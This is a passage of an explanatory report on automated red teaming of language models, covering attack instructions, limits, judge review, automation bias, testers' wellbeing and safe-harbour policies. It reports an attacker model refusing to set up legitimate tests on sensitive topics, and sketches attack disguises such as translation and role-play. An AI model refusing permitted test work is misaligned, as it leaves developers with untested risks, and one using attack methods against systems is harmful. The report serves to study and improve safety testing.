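Instructions matter much less than the choice of target when some targets are far better defended than others. The researchers conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the target, and this is true of their five open models, where a typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by about 1.3 and a typical change of risk area by about 1.2. But when they added a leading commercial model as a sixth target, the same calculation gives a factor of about 5.7 for a change of target.

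The researchers also repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker. The effects of length and risk wording held up. The effects of examples and definitions lost statistical significance, and regained it only when the researchers removed the part of their statistical model that allows for other differences between the five originals. Those differences are the main reason to doubt these effects.

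This is enough evidence for a red team to keep its instructions with its results, since a low success rate may reflect the instructions as much as the target. It is too weak to justify adding examples or deleting definitions. A team can easily test the effect of examples by running the same instructions with and without them, which would avoid mixing that effect with other differences between templates.

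### Setting permission and limits

Someone with authority over the target system has to agree to the attack, and their decision can determine which systems get tested. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no replies and left those models out. They tested one commercial model family that they had authorised access to, and otherwise only open models whose licences allow such attacks.

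Permission usually comes with limits, which rely on judgement when they are written for people. Gray Swan's instructions told security professionals not to delete data or shut down services, but to record when they could have. If an action seemed likely to do more harm than good, they had to stop and ask. An automated attacker may not recognise when it should stop, and it can act hundreds of times before anyone checks.

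The team therefore has to turn each limit into something software can enforce. The online shop could give the attacker a copy of the checkout filled with invented customers, so that a successful attack can't send out real goods or reveal a real address. It could also block the attacker from sending email and cap the number of messages. Such caps are common in automated attacks, and whoever sets them influences the success rate. PAIR, the method Feffer and colleagues used to refine their attacks, normally stops after 20 queries.

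### Reviewing the findings

Automated red teaming can quickly produce more results than people can read. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes how an agent from Dreadnode, the company behind Crucible, tested Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025. One operator stated 68 goals in ordinary language. The agent chose the attack methods and ways to disguise each request, such as translation or role-play, then wrote and ran the code. In about three hours, it completed 674 attacks made up of 7,727 attempts.

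The table shows how long one person would need to read the results, assuming three minutes for each.

| What the reviewer reads | Number | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rated critical | 232 | 12 hours |
| Full and partial successes | 421 | 21 hours |
| All attacks | 674 | 34 hours |
| All attempts | 7,727 | 386 hours |

Three hours of automated testing produces most of a working week of reading, even if the reviewer reads only one result per attack. At the same pace, reading the 20,812 responses in the experiment on instructions would take about 1,040 hours, or half a working year.

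Dreadnode's platform lets a reviewer overrule the judge, for example by changing a jailbreak to a refusal, and then recalculates the totals. The developers included this feature because an AI judge may mistake a partial answer full of warnings for a complete jailbreak. They don't say how many verdicts the operator changed in the Llama Scout test. An independent check would have been especially useful there because the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi, wrote the attacks and judged them.

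A reader can see that the paper's headline success rate needs checking by comparing two totals, without reading any harmful responses. The paper reports a rate of 85%, which matches 573 findings out of 674 attacks. But it also counts 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. These numbers add up only if the 152 low-scoring findings among the 573 are also counted as refusals. Without those 152, the success rate is 62%.

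### Tests that the agent refuses to run

In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the Dreadnode agent's developers, says that the agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model classifies the operator's goal as harmful. This happens with sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it leaves reviewers with no test to check for mistakes. The developers chose Kimi for the Llama Scout test because of these refusals. When Dheekonda spoke, they had not finished their full tests on such weapons and on child safety.

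Feffer and colleagues had a similar problem. Their attacker model refused to write attacks when it could reason before answering, so they turned off its reasoning.

These refusals leave gaps in coverage where a failure could do the most damage, and careless reporting can make untested goals look like failed attacks. Suppose the shop gives an agent ten goals, and the agent refuses to attempt the two that involve customers' addresses. If the other eight attacks fail, the shop might record no successes in ten goals. It should record no successes in eight goals and two goals untested, because it has learned nothing about whether the addresses are safe.

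A person then has to decide how to fill the gap. The shop could ask a human tester to write those two attacks, or switch to a model with fewer restrictions. But that model may be a weaker attacker, so a failed attack would be less reassuring.

### Checking a sample

When there is too much to read, people can check a random sample. At three minutes each, 100 checks take five hours, compared with 34 hours for checking everything.

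A judge can still make errors even if 100 checks find none. If it is wrong 3% of the time, the chance that 100 randomly chosen verdicts are all right is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. A sample of 100 with no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate of 2%. In Dreadnode's test, 3% would be about 20 attacks. When a sample has no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks, or 15 hours.

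A random sample is also likely to miss a single serious mistake. If the judge had dismissed one dangerous response among the 674 results, a sample of 100 would have only a 15% chance of including it.

Reviewers can use their time better by sampling each kind of verdict separately. For the Llama Scout test, they could read all 232 critical findings and a random 100 of the 253 refusals, which would take about 17 hours. If none of those 100 refusals was actually a successful attack, they could be 95% confident that the judge had missed no more than five successful attacks among all 253.

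Separate samples for each label also reveal weaknesses that an overall average hides. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled 105 responses without help from AI, and the automated labels matched 69% of them. They matched 35 of the 38 responses that the person labelled as compliance, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. With only one human rater, it is hard to tell how many mismatches were the automated judge's errors, but a team using this judge would at least know to examine the safe help label first.

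### Do reviewers accept the machine's verdict too easily?

Reviewing a sample is useful only if the reviewer would notice a wrong verdict. *Automation bias* is the habit of relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and says that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the software and whether people are held accountable.

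The closest evidence from red teaming comes from Park and colleagues, who had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without AI assistance. With assistance, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the software's assessments and draft reports with little change. This is a warning sign, though accepting an assessment is a mistake only if it is wrong. No one seems to have published an experiment that mixes wrong assessments into a red team's findings and counts how many the reviewers catch.

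Research on similar tasks suggests that people checking a model's judgments would miss many of its mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. These majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when people couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could. People who saw the suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster.

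A red team that shows reviewers its judge's verdicts and then uses their labels to validate the judge will overestimate the judge's accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4 itself hadn't improved.

The themes were open to interpretation, so some people may have been right to change their minds. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) instead studied questions about tutoring that had a correct answer. When the AI suggested a wrong label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5% of the time. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. Expertise helped, but the tutors were still far from reliable reviewers.

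Red-teamers can also trust automation too little. In *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that false alarms often cause people to stop using a tool. When a model is well defended, most of a judge's alarms can easily be false, which could lead reviewers to dismiss the real ones.

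The simplest precaution is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Adding an explanation to the verdict is riskier, because explanations can make people rely on the verdict more. Explanations help mainly when checking the verdict is much easier than working out the answer alone.

Two recent projects hid the machine's answer in this way. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed people a model's labels only after they had chosen their own, and the comparison revealed some correct labels that people had overlooked. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) gave two people 20 cases that an automated test had failed and 40 that it had passed, without the test results. An AI judge assessed the same cases. It agreed moderately with one person (a kappa of 0.44) but barely better than chance with the other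 (0.15), so a team that uses only one reviewer may get a score that reflects that reviewer more than the judge.

### Deciding what to do

Once reviewers have confirmed a finding, someone has to decide how much it matters. Dreadnode's platform calculates severity from the judge's score and the category of harm, but doesn't take the product's purpose into account. If Llama Scout ran a shop's chatbot, the platform would rate writing a computer virus on request as critical, but the shop might reasonably first fix a flaw that exposes customers' addresses.

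Help Net Security warns that a screen showing 232 critical findings, each tagged with the relevant security standard, is easy to mistake for security. Somebody still has to take responsibility for deciding which findings the organisation will fix, which it will accept as known risks and which were scoring errors.

Park and colleagues asked four practitioners what they would need before acting on the results of an AI-assisted test. The practitioners wanted to know which risks the test had covered, how the software had produced each finding, and how well the software itself worked. They also wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a fix.

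A team has to repeat an attack more than once to check whether a repair worked. An attack that works 29% of the time, like AutoRISE's prompts against GPT-5.4, would fail on a single attempt 71% of the time even without a repair. It takes nine failures in a row for the chance of this happening without a repair to fall below 5% (0.71⁹ ≈ 0.046). The team therefore needs to keep the exact attack and the model's settings, and somebody has to decide how many failures in a row count as a repair.

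### Occasional audits or approval at every stage?

An organisation could let software run the whole process and audit it from time to time, or require a person to approve each stage.

Speed is the main argument for audits. If a person had to approve each of Dreadnode's 674 results, a three-hour test would take a week, and few companies would repeat it after every update. Approving every result may also be less careful than it sounds. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research which holds that effective overseers must understand the system, be able to change what it does, stay in control of their own actions and want to do the job properly. Fatigue undermines the third condition, and a reviewer on the 600th approval of the week is likely to be tired. A rested reviewer who checks 100 results without seeing the verdicts could well catch more errors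 than a tired one who sees every verdict in advance.

An audit comes too late for some mistakes. It can't restore data that an attacker has deleted from a live system. It can reveal that the instructions left out an important risk, but only after the organisation has paid for the test and perhaps released the product. A person can prevent both problems by spending an hour or two approving the instructions and limits beforehand, however many attacks follow.

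Handing the audit to another AI model would save time, but seeing the first verdict may influence the model as it would a person. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a false claim about the result of an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. An AI auditor therefore shouldn't see the first verdict either.

It is probably better to require approval before a test and before any decision to accept a risk, and to rely on blind samples in between. The sample size should depend on the test. The shop could run its discount test every night, with a program checking whether the checkout applied a forbidden discount, and have someone look at a few dozen conversations each month. If the shop then lets the chatbot issue refunds, the old instructions and limits will no longer fit, and a person should rewrite both before the next run.

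## How does automation affect red-teamers' work and health?

Somebody has to read the results a red team samples, and many are unpleasant. Automation can spare people from provoking harmful material, but it can also leave them reading more of the worst of it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. Researchers have proposed many ways to protect red-teamers but have tested them mostly on other people, such as content moderators.

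### Reading harm and provoking it

Red-teamers have to produce harmful material, whereas content moderators mostly react to what other people have made, deciding whether posts break a platform's rules. According to Gillespie and colleagues, red-teamers take on an adversary's persona, invent a plan that this person might use, and judge the harm in the result. Some also study the people they imitate. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed a red-teamer who read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk.

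*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming as *interactional labour* and suggests several ways it could cause harm. One is *moral injury*, the guilt or shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's morals. A related theory holds that people become distressed when they see a gap between who they are and who they think they should be. A red-teamer who is good at inventing abuse may start to wonder what this reveals about their character. Role-play is another risk, since some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life.

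Much of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from activities very different from red teaming. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. A closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner who answered questions wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text. People can therefore find it stressful to harm something artificial, but short-term stress in an experiment isn't evidence of lasting illness.

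There is little direct evidence about red-teamers. *AURA* surveyed 67 content workers in mid-2023, including nine red-teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red-teamers. It found that the better people were at attacking a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. Survey respondents overall, however, rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. When 14 content workers later reviewed the findings in workshops, moral injury was among the three problems they were least inclined to recognise. Only one of the 14 described their role as testing AI, so red-teamers might have answered differently.

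Red-teamers' experiences vary. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers in Anthropic's early project felt positive about their tasks, whereas distress rose among Korean participants who tested for prejudice against themselves.

Automation could help red-teamers most by easing guilt about having written an attack. One red-teamer in *AURA* liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because they could think, "I didn't come up with this". An attacker model could offer the same relief. It would also make the job more like content moderation, because red-teamers would mostly be reading.

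### What red-teamers report about their jobs

*Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They included employees, outsourced testers, university researchers and a product manager. Their average age was 26, more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women.

Most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One outsourced red-teamer said the company gave some guidance in meetings but left people responsible for their own mental health. Red-teamers comforted one another or kept quiet, and some felt they were adding to their colleagues' distress. The strain was worst for people who had to label violent or pornographic images and videos. One interviewee compared repetitive labelling to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two.

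Red-teamers also tended to have little standing in their organisations. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the *blue team*, the group that defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One outsourced tester recalled a boss hinting that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later.

One of the two women in the study said that a team checking AI-generated pornography had once been mostly male. Some of the men who found the work uncomfortable left, and others moved to different tasks. She said managers saw women as more stable and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them the work.

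These interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through social networks and asked participants to recommend others, so several may have come from the same circles. They may also have had trouble finding people who had quit in distress, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The account of women taking over the pornography work comes mainly from one person, and 15 of the 17 interviewees were men, so the study only weakly supports its broader claim that women often do red teaming. The researchers conclude that red teaming generative AI is psychologically riskier than traditional software testing, but they didn't measure anyone's health or interview traditional testers for comparison.

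### How far does the comparison with content moderation go?

Gillespie and colleagues warn that AI companies could repeat the history of social media content moderation. Platforms first asked their own employees to judge harmful posts, and those employees often underestimated harms to people unlike themselves. The companies then moved much of the work to contractors, often overseas, who had less job security, few chances of promotion and non-disclosure agreements that discouraged complaints. Some moderators developed PTSD and sued their employers. Most major platforms now offer mental health support, though many were slow to offer it.

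Zhang and colleagues use content moderation to warn about automation. Platforms automated moderation partly to cut the cost of human moderators, and it remains unclear whether this made moderation more effective. The moderators who stayed had to work faster without more support. Automated filters could also create work by flagging harmless posts, such as posts about LGBTQ+ topics, which people then had to review. They also argue that sympathetic campaigns portraying moderators mainly as victims encouraged companies to automate the work instead of improving conditions.

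Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of both essays, as well as of *AURA* and *When Testing AI Tests Us*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four independent teams.

The comparison is strongest on employment, because AI companies use similar outsourcing arrangements and confidentiality rules, and sometimes the same workers. Five of the nine red-teamers in the *AURA* survey also labelled data, and four of those five moderated content as well.

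The comparison with content moderators is weaker for the work itself. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* describes moderators who often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and may make thousands in a shift. The nine red-teamers in *AURA* spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, while 61% of all the survey's respondents spent 30 to 40 hours. That gap may have narrowed since 2023, when red teaming was seldom a full-time job. Moderators see recordings of real victims, whereas red-teamers usually see generated text or images. Red-teamers may feel guiltier, though, because they caused the content to be generated.

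Another difference is that users determine what arrives in a moderator's queue, while a red team creates its own. This gives employers more room to protect red-teamers. If nobody reviews a violent post, other people may see it, but if a red team stops for the day, the test takes longer or covers less.

### Three aims for automation

Zhang and colleagues don't oppose automation, but they want developers to judge it by more than speed and cost. They propose three aims.

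*Proficiency* means that tools should make workers more skilled. An expert could write one good attack and have software produce variations, or new staff could train on examples that start mild and gradually become more severe.

*Agency* means that workers should keep making the decisions that need their judgement. Software could flag obvious violations and leave the subtle ones to people.

*Adaptability* means that methods should fit the place and the community. Automated moderation has removed permitted pictures of women breastfeeding, and Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Zhang and colleagues want people to keep designing some tests for particular settings to avoid similar mistakes in red teaming.

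Protecting workers from disturbing material can conflict with giving them context and agency. One participant in *AURA* wanted to see images unfiltered to understand their context, while another needed them in black and white. A tool that always hides the details would protect the second person but hinder the first. Letting each worker choose preserves agency, but some will then see more disturbing material than they have to.

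### Does automation reduce exposure?

Automation spares people from inventing abusive prompts and reading every reply. It also rewords prompts, a repetitive task that Zhang and colleagues say can worsen fatigue.

But automation also increases the number of attacks. Suppose a red-teamer writes 200 messages a week to test whether a chatbot produces racist abuse, and reads all 200 replies, 20 of which are abusive. An attacker model then takes over and sends 5,000 messages with the same success rate, and a perfect judge finds the 500 abusive replies.

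| Who attacks | What the red-teamer reads | Replies read | Abusive replies read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red-teamer | Everything | 200 | 20 |
| Software | Every success | 500 | 500 |
| Software | A sample of successes | 50 | 50 |

Even with the sample, the red-teamer reads a quarter as many replies as before but two and a half times as much abuse. However, the red-teamer no longer has to write 200 provocations. Whether this change reduces distress overall depends on how much of the distress comes from writing and how much from reading, which nobody has measured.

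Pendse and colleagues also warn that automated attackers may perform poorly on kinds of harm that are rare in their training data, which would leave people to provoke and document the most extreme material. This is a prediction, and a better attacker model might handle such material too.

People may also have to do distressing work before automation can protect anyone. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people label harmful content to train the tools meant to spare them from labelling it. The labelling could still reduce overall exposure if one set of labels is used in many later tests, but the labellers may not be the ones who benefit. If the labellers are contractors at another company, the red team's records won't include their distress.

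Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining workers less visible. A company that describes its red teaming as automated may see little reason to pay for counselling.

### Protections from other professions

Pendse and colleagues look for protections in four professions that share part of a red-teamer's job.

| Profession | Shared difficulty | Suggestions for red teams |
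|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing disturbing characters | Routines for leaving the role, separate accounts for attacks, group discussions |
| Therapists | Facing suffering that never seems to end | Varied assignments, reminders of the work's purpose |
| Conflict photographers | Recording terrible events in detail | Personal plans for spotting stress, rituals before and after work, support staff who know the job |
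| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Smaller images, muted sound, paid peer supporters, news of what the work achieved |

Actors call leaving a role *de-roling*. A red-teamer could do this by thinking of the malicious user as a separate person working alongside them, which may make it easier to believe that the cruel ideas belong to the character. Some photographers and journalists treat disturbing images like radiation, which is more dangerous at higher doses. They learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and reduce their exposure when these appear.

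These suggestions are plausible, but a profession's use of a technique doesn't prove that it works, even in that profession. One of the photographers' rituals is to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. In *No Evidence of Protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested this ritual on 202 online workers, who judged whether 32 images, most of them disturbing, broke a platform's rules. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the workers to imagine the glass and reminded them three times.

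Imagining the glass made no difference to anxiety, mood or the number of unwanted memories. On a scale from 6 to 24, average anxiety rose from about 9 to 14 in both groups. In the five minutes of reading that followed, people who had imagined the glass had an average of 9.4 unwanted memories of the images, compared with 9.9 for the others. Their memories were somewhat less vivid and intrusive, but not significantly less distressing. McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending the technique because it could give people a false sense of protection. Their experiment covered a single session, which was too short to rule out a small benefit over months of work.

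Pleasant distractions can also backfire. McDonough and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which experienced moderators became more stressed when they saw pictures of baby animals and other cheerful subjects during breaks. Pendse and colleagues suggest regularly showing red-teamers creative and positive examples of AI output. Their suggestion is similar enough to the cheerful pictures, though not identical, that it is worth testing before anyone adopts it.

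### Which protections have evidence behind them?

Results for blurring images are mixed. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested six screen designs with online workers and found that blurring that workers could control reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring part of an image reduced negative feelings by about 26% on average. Of 107 participants, 103 could still interpret the image, but they relied mostly on the parts that weren't blurred. However, McDonough and colleagues cite newer research in which blurring images or removing their colour failed to protect people during simulated moderation.

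Blurring also works poorly for much of red teaming, because people have to read text to judge it. Eight of the nine red-teamers in *AURA* worked with text. Software could summarise a reply instead, but the summary might omit the phrase that makes the reply harmful.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that gave them resilience training during paid hours. Their secondary traumatic stress, which comes from contact with other people's trauma, stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly.

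It is encouraging that scores stayed stable among people who review graphic material full time, but the study can't show that the programme was the reason. The study had no comparison group, and TaskUs, which employs the researchers, screens applicants for traits that might put them at risk. Only 131 of the 311 moderators had results for the final period, and the researchers don't know how many of the others had left the company. If the most distressed people left, the remaining group would look healthier than the whole workforce.

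**Counselling and support from colleagues.** All the respondents in *AURA* reported access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. One interviewee said that the wellbeing sessions were not open to outside contractors. Gillespie and colleagues point out that workers may avoid therapy because they fear stigma or falling behind on their targets, so organisers shouldn't take a lack of use as proof that nobody needed it. Pendse and colleagues describe a survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. The people in most distress may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this result doesn't prove that counselling is useless.

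There seem to be no trials of graduated exposure, rotation or the right to stop with red-teamers. Graduated exposure might prepare new staff, or it might only teach them to tolerate more. Rotation reduces each person's exposure but exposes more people to the material. It can also become unfair, as in the team that moved men away from pornography and women toward it. A written schedule that applied to everyone would make such a shift easier to notice.

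A right to stop helps red-teamers only if they can afford to use it. Workers paid per reply lose income whenever they take a break. A content worker in the *AURA* workshops was reluctant to attend even useful career events because they would take time away from assigned production hours. Employers could avoid this by paying for the full shift and leaving skipped items out of performance reviews. Automation makes that easier because the attacker model can switch to another topic while the person rests.

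A useful trial would randomly assign red-teamers to attack by hand, use ready-made prompts or review an attacker model's results, then measure their distress for several months. It would also need to follow those who quit. Kim and colleagues note that little research has examined red-teamers' mental health or how the risks depend on the severity of the content, so the trial should include both mild and severe material.

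### What happens to skill and pay?

Reviewing an attack takes different skills from inventing one. Red-teamers in *AURA* described their methods as intuitive and developed over time. If software generates all the attacks, new staff may never develop that intuition and experienced staff may lose it. Reviews may also get worse as people get used to harmful content. One content worker in *AURA* said that becoming hardened to it could cloud a person's judgement.

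If red-teamers lost their skill at attacking systems, this would eventually affect the automated tools too. A researcher in *Organization Matters* argued that automated tools need human experts to supply the first examples and principles in any new field. A company that has kept only reviewers may have nobody to do this when it launches a new kind of product.

Automation can also strengthen a red team. An outsourced tester in the same study needed many convincing examples of misinformation to test a model, but good ones were scarce. The tester had ChatGPT rewrite each example in many ways, and the whole team adopted the method. Their small red team then began to lead exercises that the blue team had dominated. The tester had chosen the tool and decided how to use it, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues mean by agency.

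The effect on pay is even less certain, and none of these studies measured it. Pay could rise if companies need fewer people but want them to direct software and recognise unusual faults, or fall if companies treat reviewing as simple labelling and send it to the cheapest contractor. Career prospects were already uneven in 2023. One worker in *AURA* moved up after showing an interest in more complex cases, while another saw no route to promotion except leaving. If software takes over the easier attacks, beginners will also have fewer chances to learn.

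The workers in *AURA* weren't worried that automation would replace them, because they thought the work needed human judgement. But they gave their interviews in mid-2023, three years before OpenAI announced GPT-Red.

The online shop could check whether its reviewers have lost skill by having them attack the chatbot every few months without help from software and recording which faults they find. It should pay them a tester's rate for that time, because testing is the more skilled job.

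## Who may test a system, and who learns the results?

A developer's own red team can usually test a system before release and get faults fixed, but the developer decides what everyone else learns. Independent researchers are freer to publish, but they may lose their accounts for testing the system. Developers also hire outside firms to run tests, and members of the public sometimes test AI systems at organised events.

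| Who tests | Access | Independence | Power to get a fault fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Deepest, often before release | Low, because the developer employs them | High, if managers listen |
| A hired outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, because the developer chooses and pays it | Depends on the contract |
| Independent researchers | Usually the released product, unless they can download the model | High, unless they fear losing access | Mostly publicity |
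| The public | Systems and tasks that an organiser picks | Depends on the organiser | Little beyond publicity |

Testing a system can require more access than the ability to send it messages. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explain that researchers often need to see the probabilities behind a model's answers, and need the model to stay the same throughout a test. With a closed product, they may not know whether the model refused an attack or a separate filter blocked it before it reached the model.

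Outside testers recruited by a developer may get better access, but they have less say over what to test. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. OpenAI selects the members, commissions the tests and decides who works on each one. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

Microsoft has tried funding outside researchers without directing their work. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. One, a research group at New York University, received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). That would pay for 125 hours at the $200 an hour that some cybersecurity professionals have earned for red teaming. But Microsoft chose the labs, and a lab that hopes for another gift may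 be slower to criticise the company.

### How account bans deter automated testing

Many AI companies' terms of service forbid users from trying to make a model misbehave, which is what red teams do. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in March 2024 and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. They found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

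Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at those three companies and at Anthropic. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem was suspended repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening a new account is difficult when a company also blocks their credit cards and email addresses. Researchers worry about lawsuits too, because American law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get around certain technical protections.

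Automated testing makes a ban more likely because it sends many suspicious messages. Suppose each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a ban. A person who sends 20 has about a 2% chance of losing the account, while an attacker model that sends 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. A ban partway through also leaves the remaining goals untested. Companies can't easily make an exception for researchers, because automated red teaming looks much like an automated attack by a criminal. Help Net Security also notes that tools for detecting this activity remain underdeveloped.

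Some researchers respond by studying milder risks. Others choose models they can download and attack on their own computers, where nobody can suspend their access. This helps explain why so much of the published research concerns Meta's Llama models.

The evidence for this deterrent effect is informal. Longpre et al. drew on conversations among themselves and with colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. This left out people the rules had scared away, so the account may understate the problem. On the other hand, the researchers were asking for protections that would benefit their own work, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

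### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its published rules. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise those testers' accounts. Both would cover testing for anything the company's usage policy forbids a model to produce, including hate speech and misinformation, whereas older safe harbours mostly cover traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account.

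In return, researchers would test only the systems a company had listed, and avoid disrupting them or harming their users. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also report any fault promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Under this proposal, legal protection depends on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who claimed to be a researcher but stole customers' data would have broken the rules and could still be sued. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed it to be in 2024.

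Judging conduct afterwards works less well for account bans, because a company may have to decide quickly whether to block a suspicious account. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions:

- **Approval beforehand.** A university or nonprofit approves researchers and gives them traceable access keys. The institution is responsible for any misuse.
- **Appeal afterwards.** The company may suspend an account, but it must explain why, offer a transparent appeal and restore the account if the research was in good faith.

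Prior approval suits automated testing better than appeals do, because a successful appeal comes too late to save an interrupted test. But it also creates a new gatekeeper. Companies might approve only a few partner institutions and exclude their critics, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

Neither promise protects researchers from criminal charges. Getting a model to generate certain images is illegal in some places, whatever the purpose. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

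### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard promise that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, takes no legal action, and supports researchers if someone else sues them. The company also grants "limited exemptions" from its terms of service, which is weaker than a clear promise not to suspend accounts. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer in the announcement, but doesn't say that Anthropic or any other AI developer has adopted the promise.

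The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the online shop adopted it, a student could attack the shop's chatbot without fear of a lawsuit from the shop. But if the chatbot runs on another company's model, the shop can't make promises on that company's behalf. The model's developer might see thousands of suspicious messages from the shop's account and suspend it.

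Anthropic's disclosure policy, which CyberScoop describes, is poorly suited to automated testing. Anthropic asks security researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One successful attack may prove that, but measuring how often an attack works takes many attempts. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

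### A public exercise in nine countries

Public events avoid many of these problems because the organisers arrange permission in advance. They can also be very large. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants in a month-long contest, held with the UK's AI Security Institute, made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times.

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that governments should help run red-teaming exercises. A country can supply a more varied red team than one company can, and small firms that build on other companies' models get testing they might not be able to afford. The paper outlines three exercises from late 2024 but gives few results, and its authors include people from the organisations that ran the exercises.

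The best documented of the three is the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran it with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit, and the companies behind the models agreed to take part. The in-person event included 54 people from nine Asian countries, with expertise in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Another 308 people from seven countries joined online.

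Participants tried to get four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to express cultural bias in English and in regional languages. In workshops beforehand, the in-person participants chose the biases that most concerned them. The group from India added caste, and the group from Vietnam wanted to test for prejudice against young people.

Participants had to write as ordinary users. The instructions ruled out asking for a story about a Japanese woman who fails at work because women are less capable. In an acceptable message, the user said that a new colleague might soon become pregnant and asked how to raise doubts with the boss about keeping her. Participants flagged the replies they considered biased, and trained annotators decided which of them counted as biased.

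**The findings.** IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these totals:

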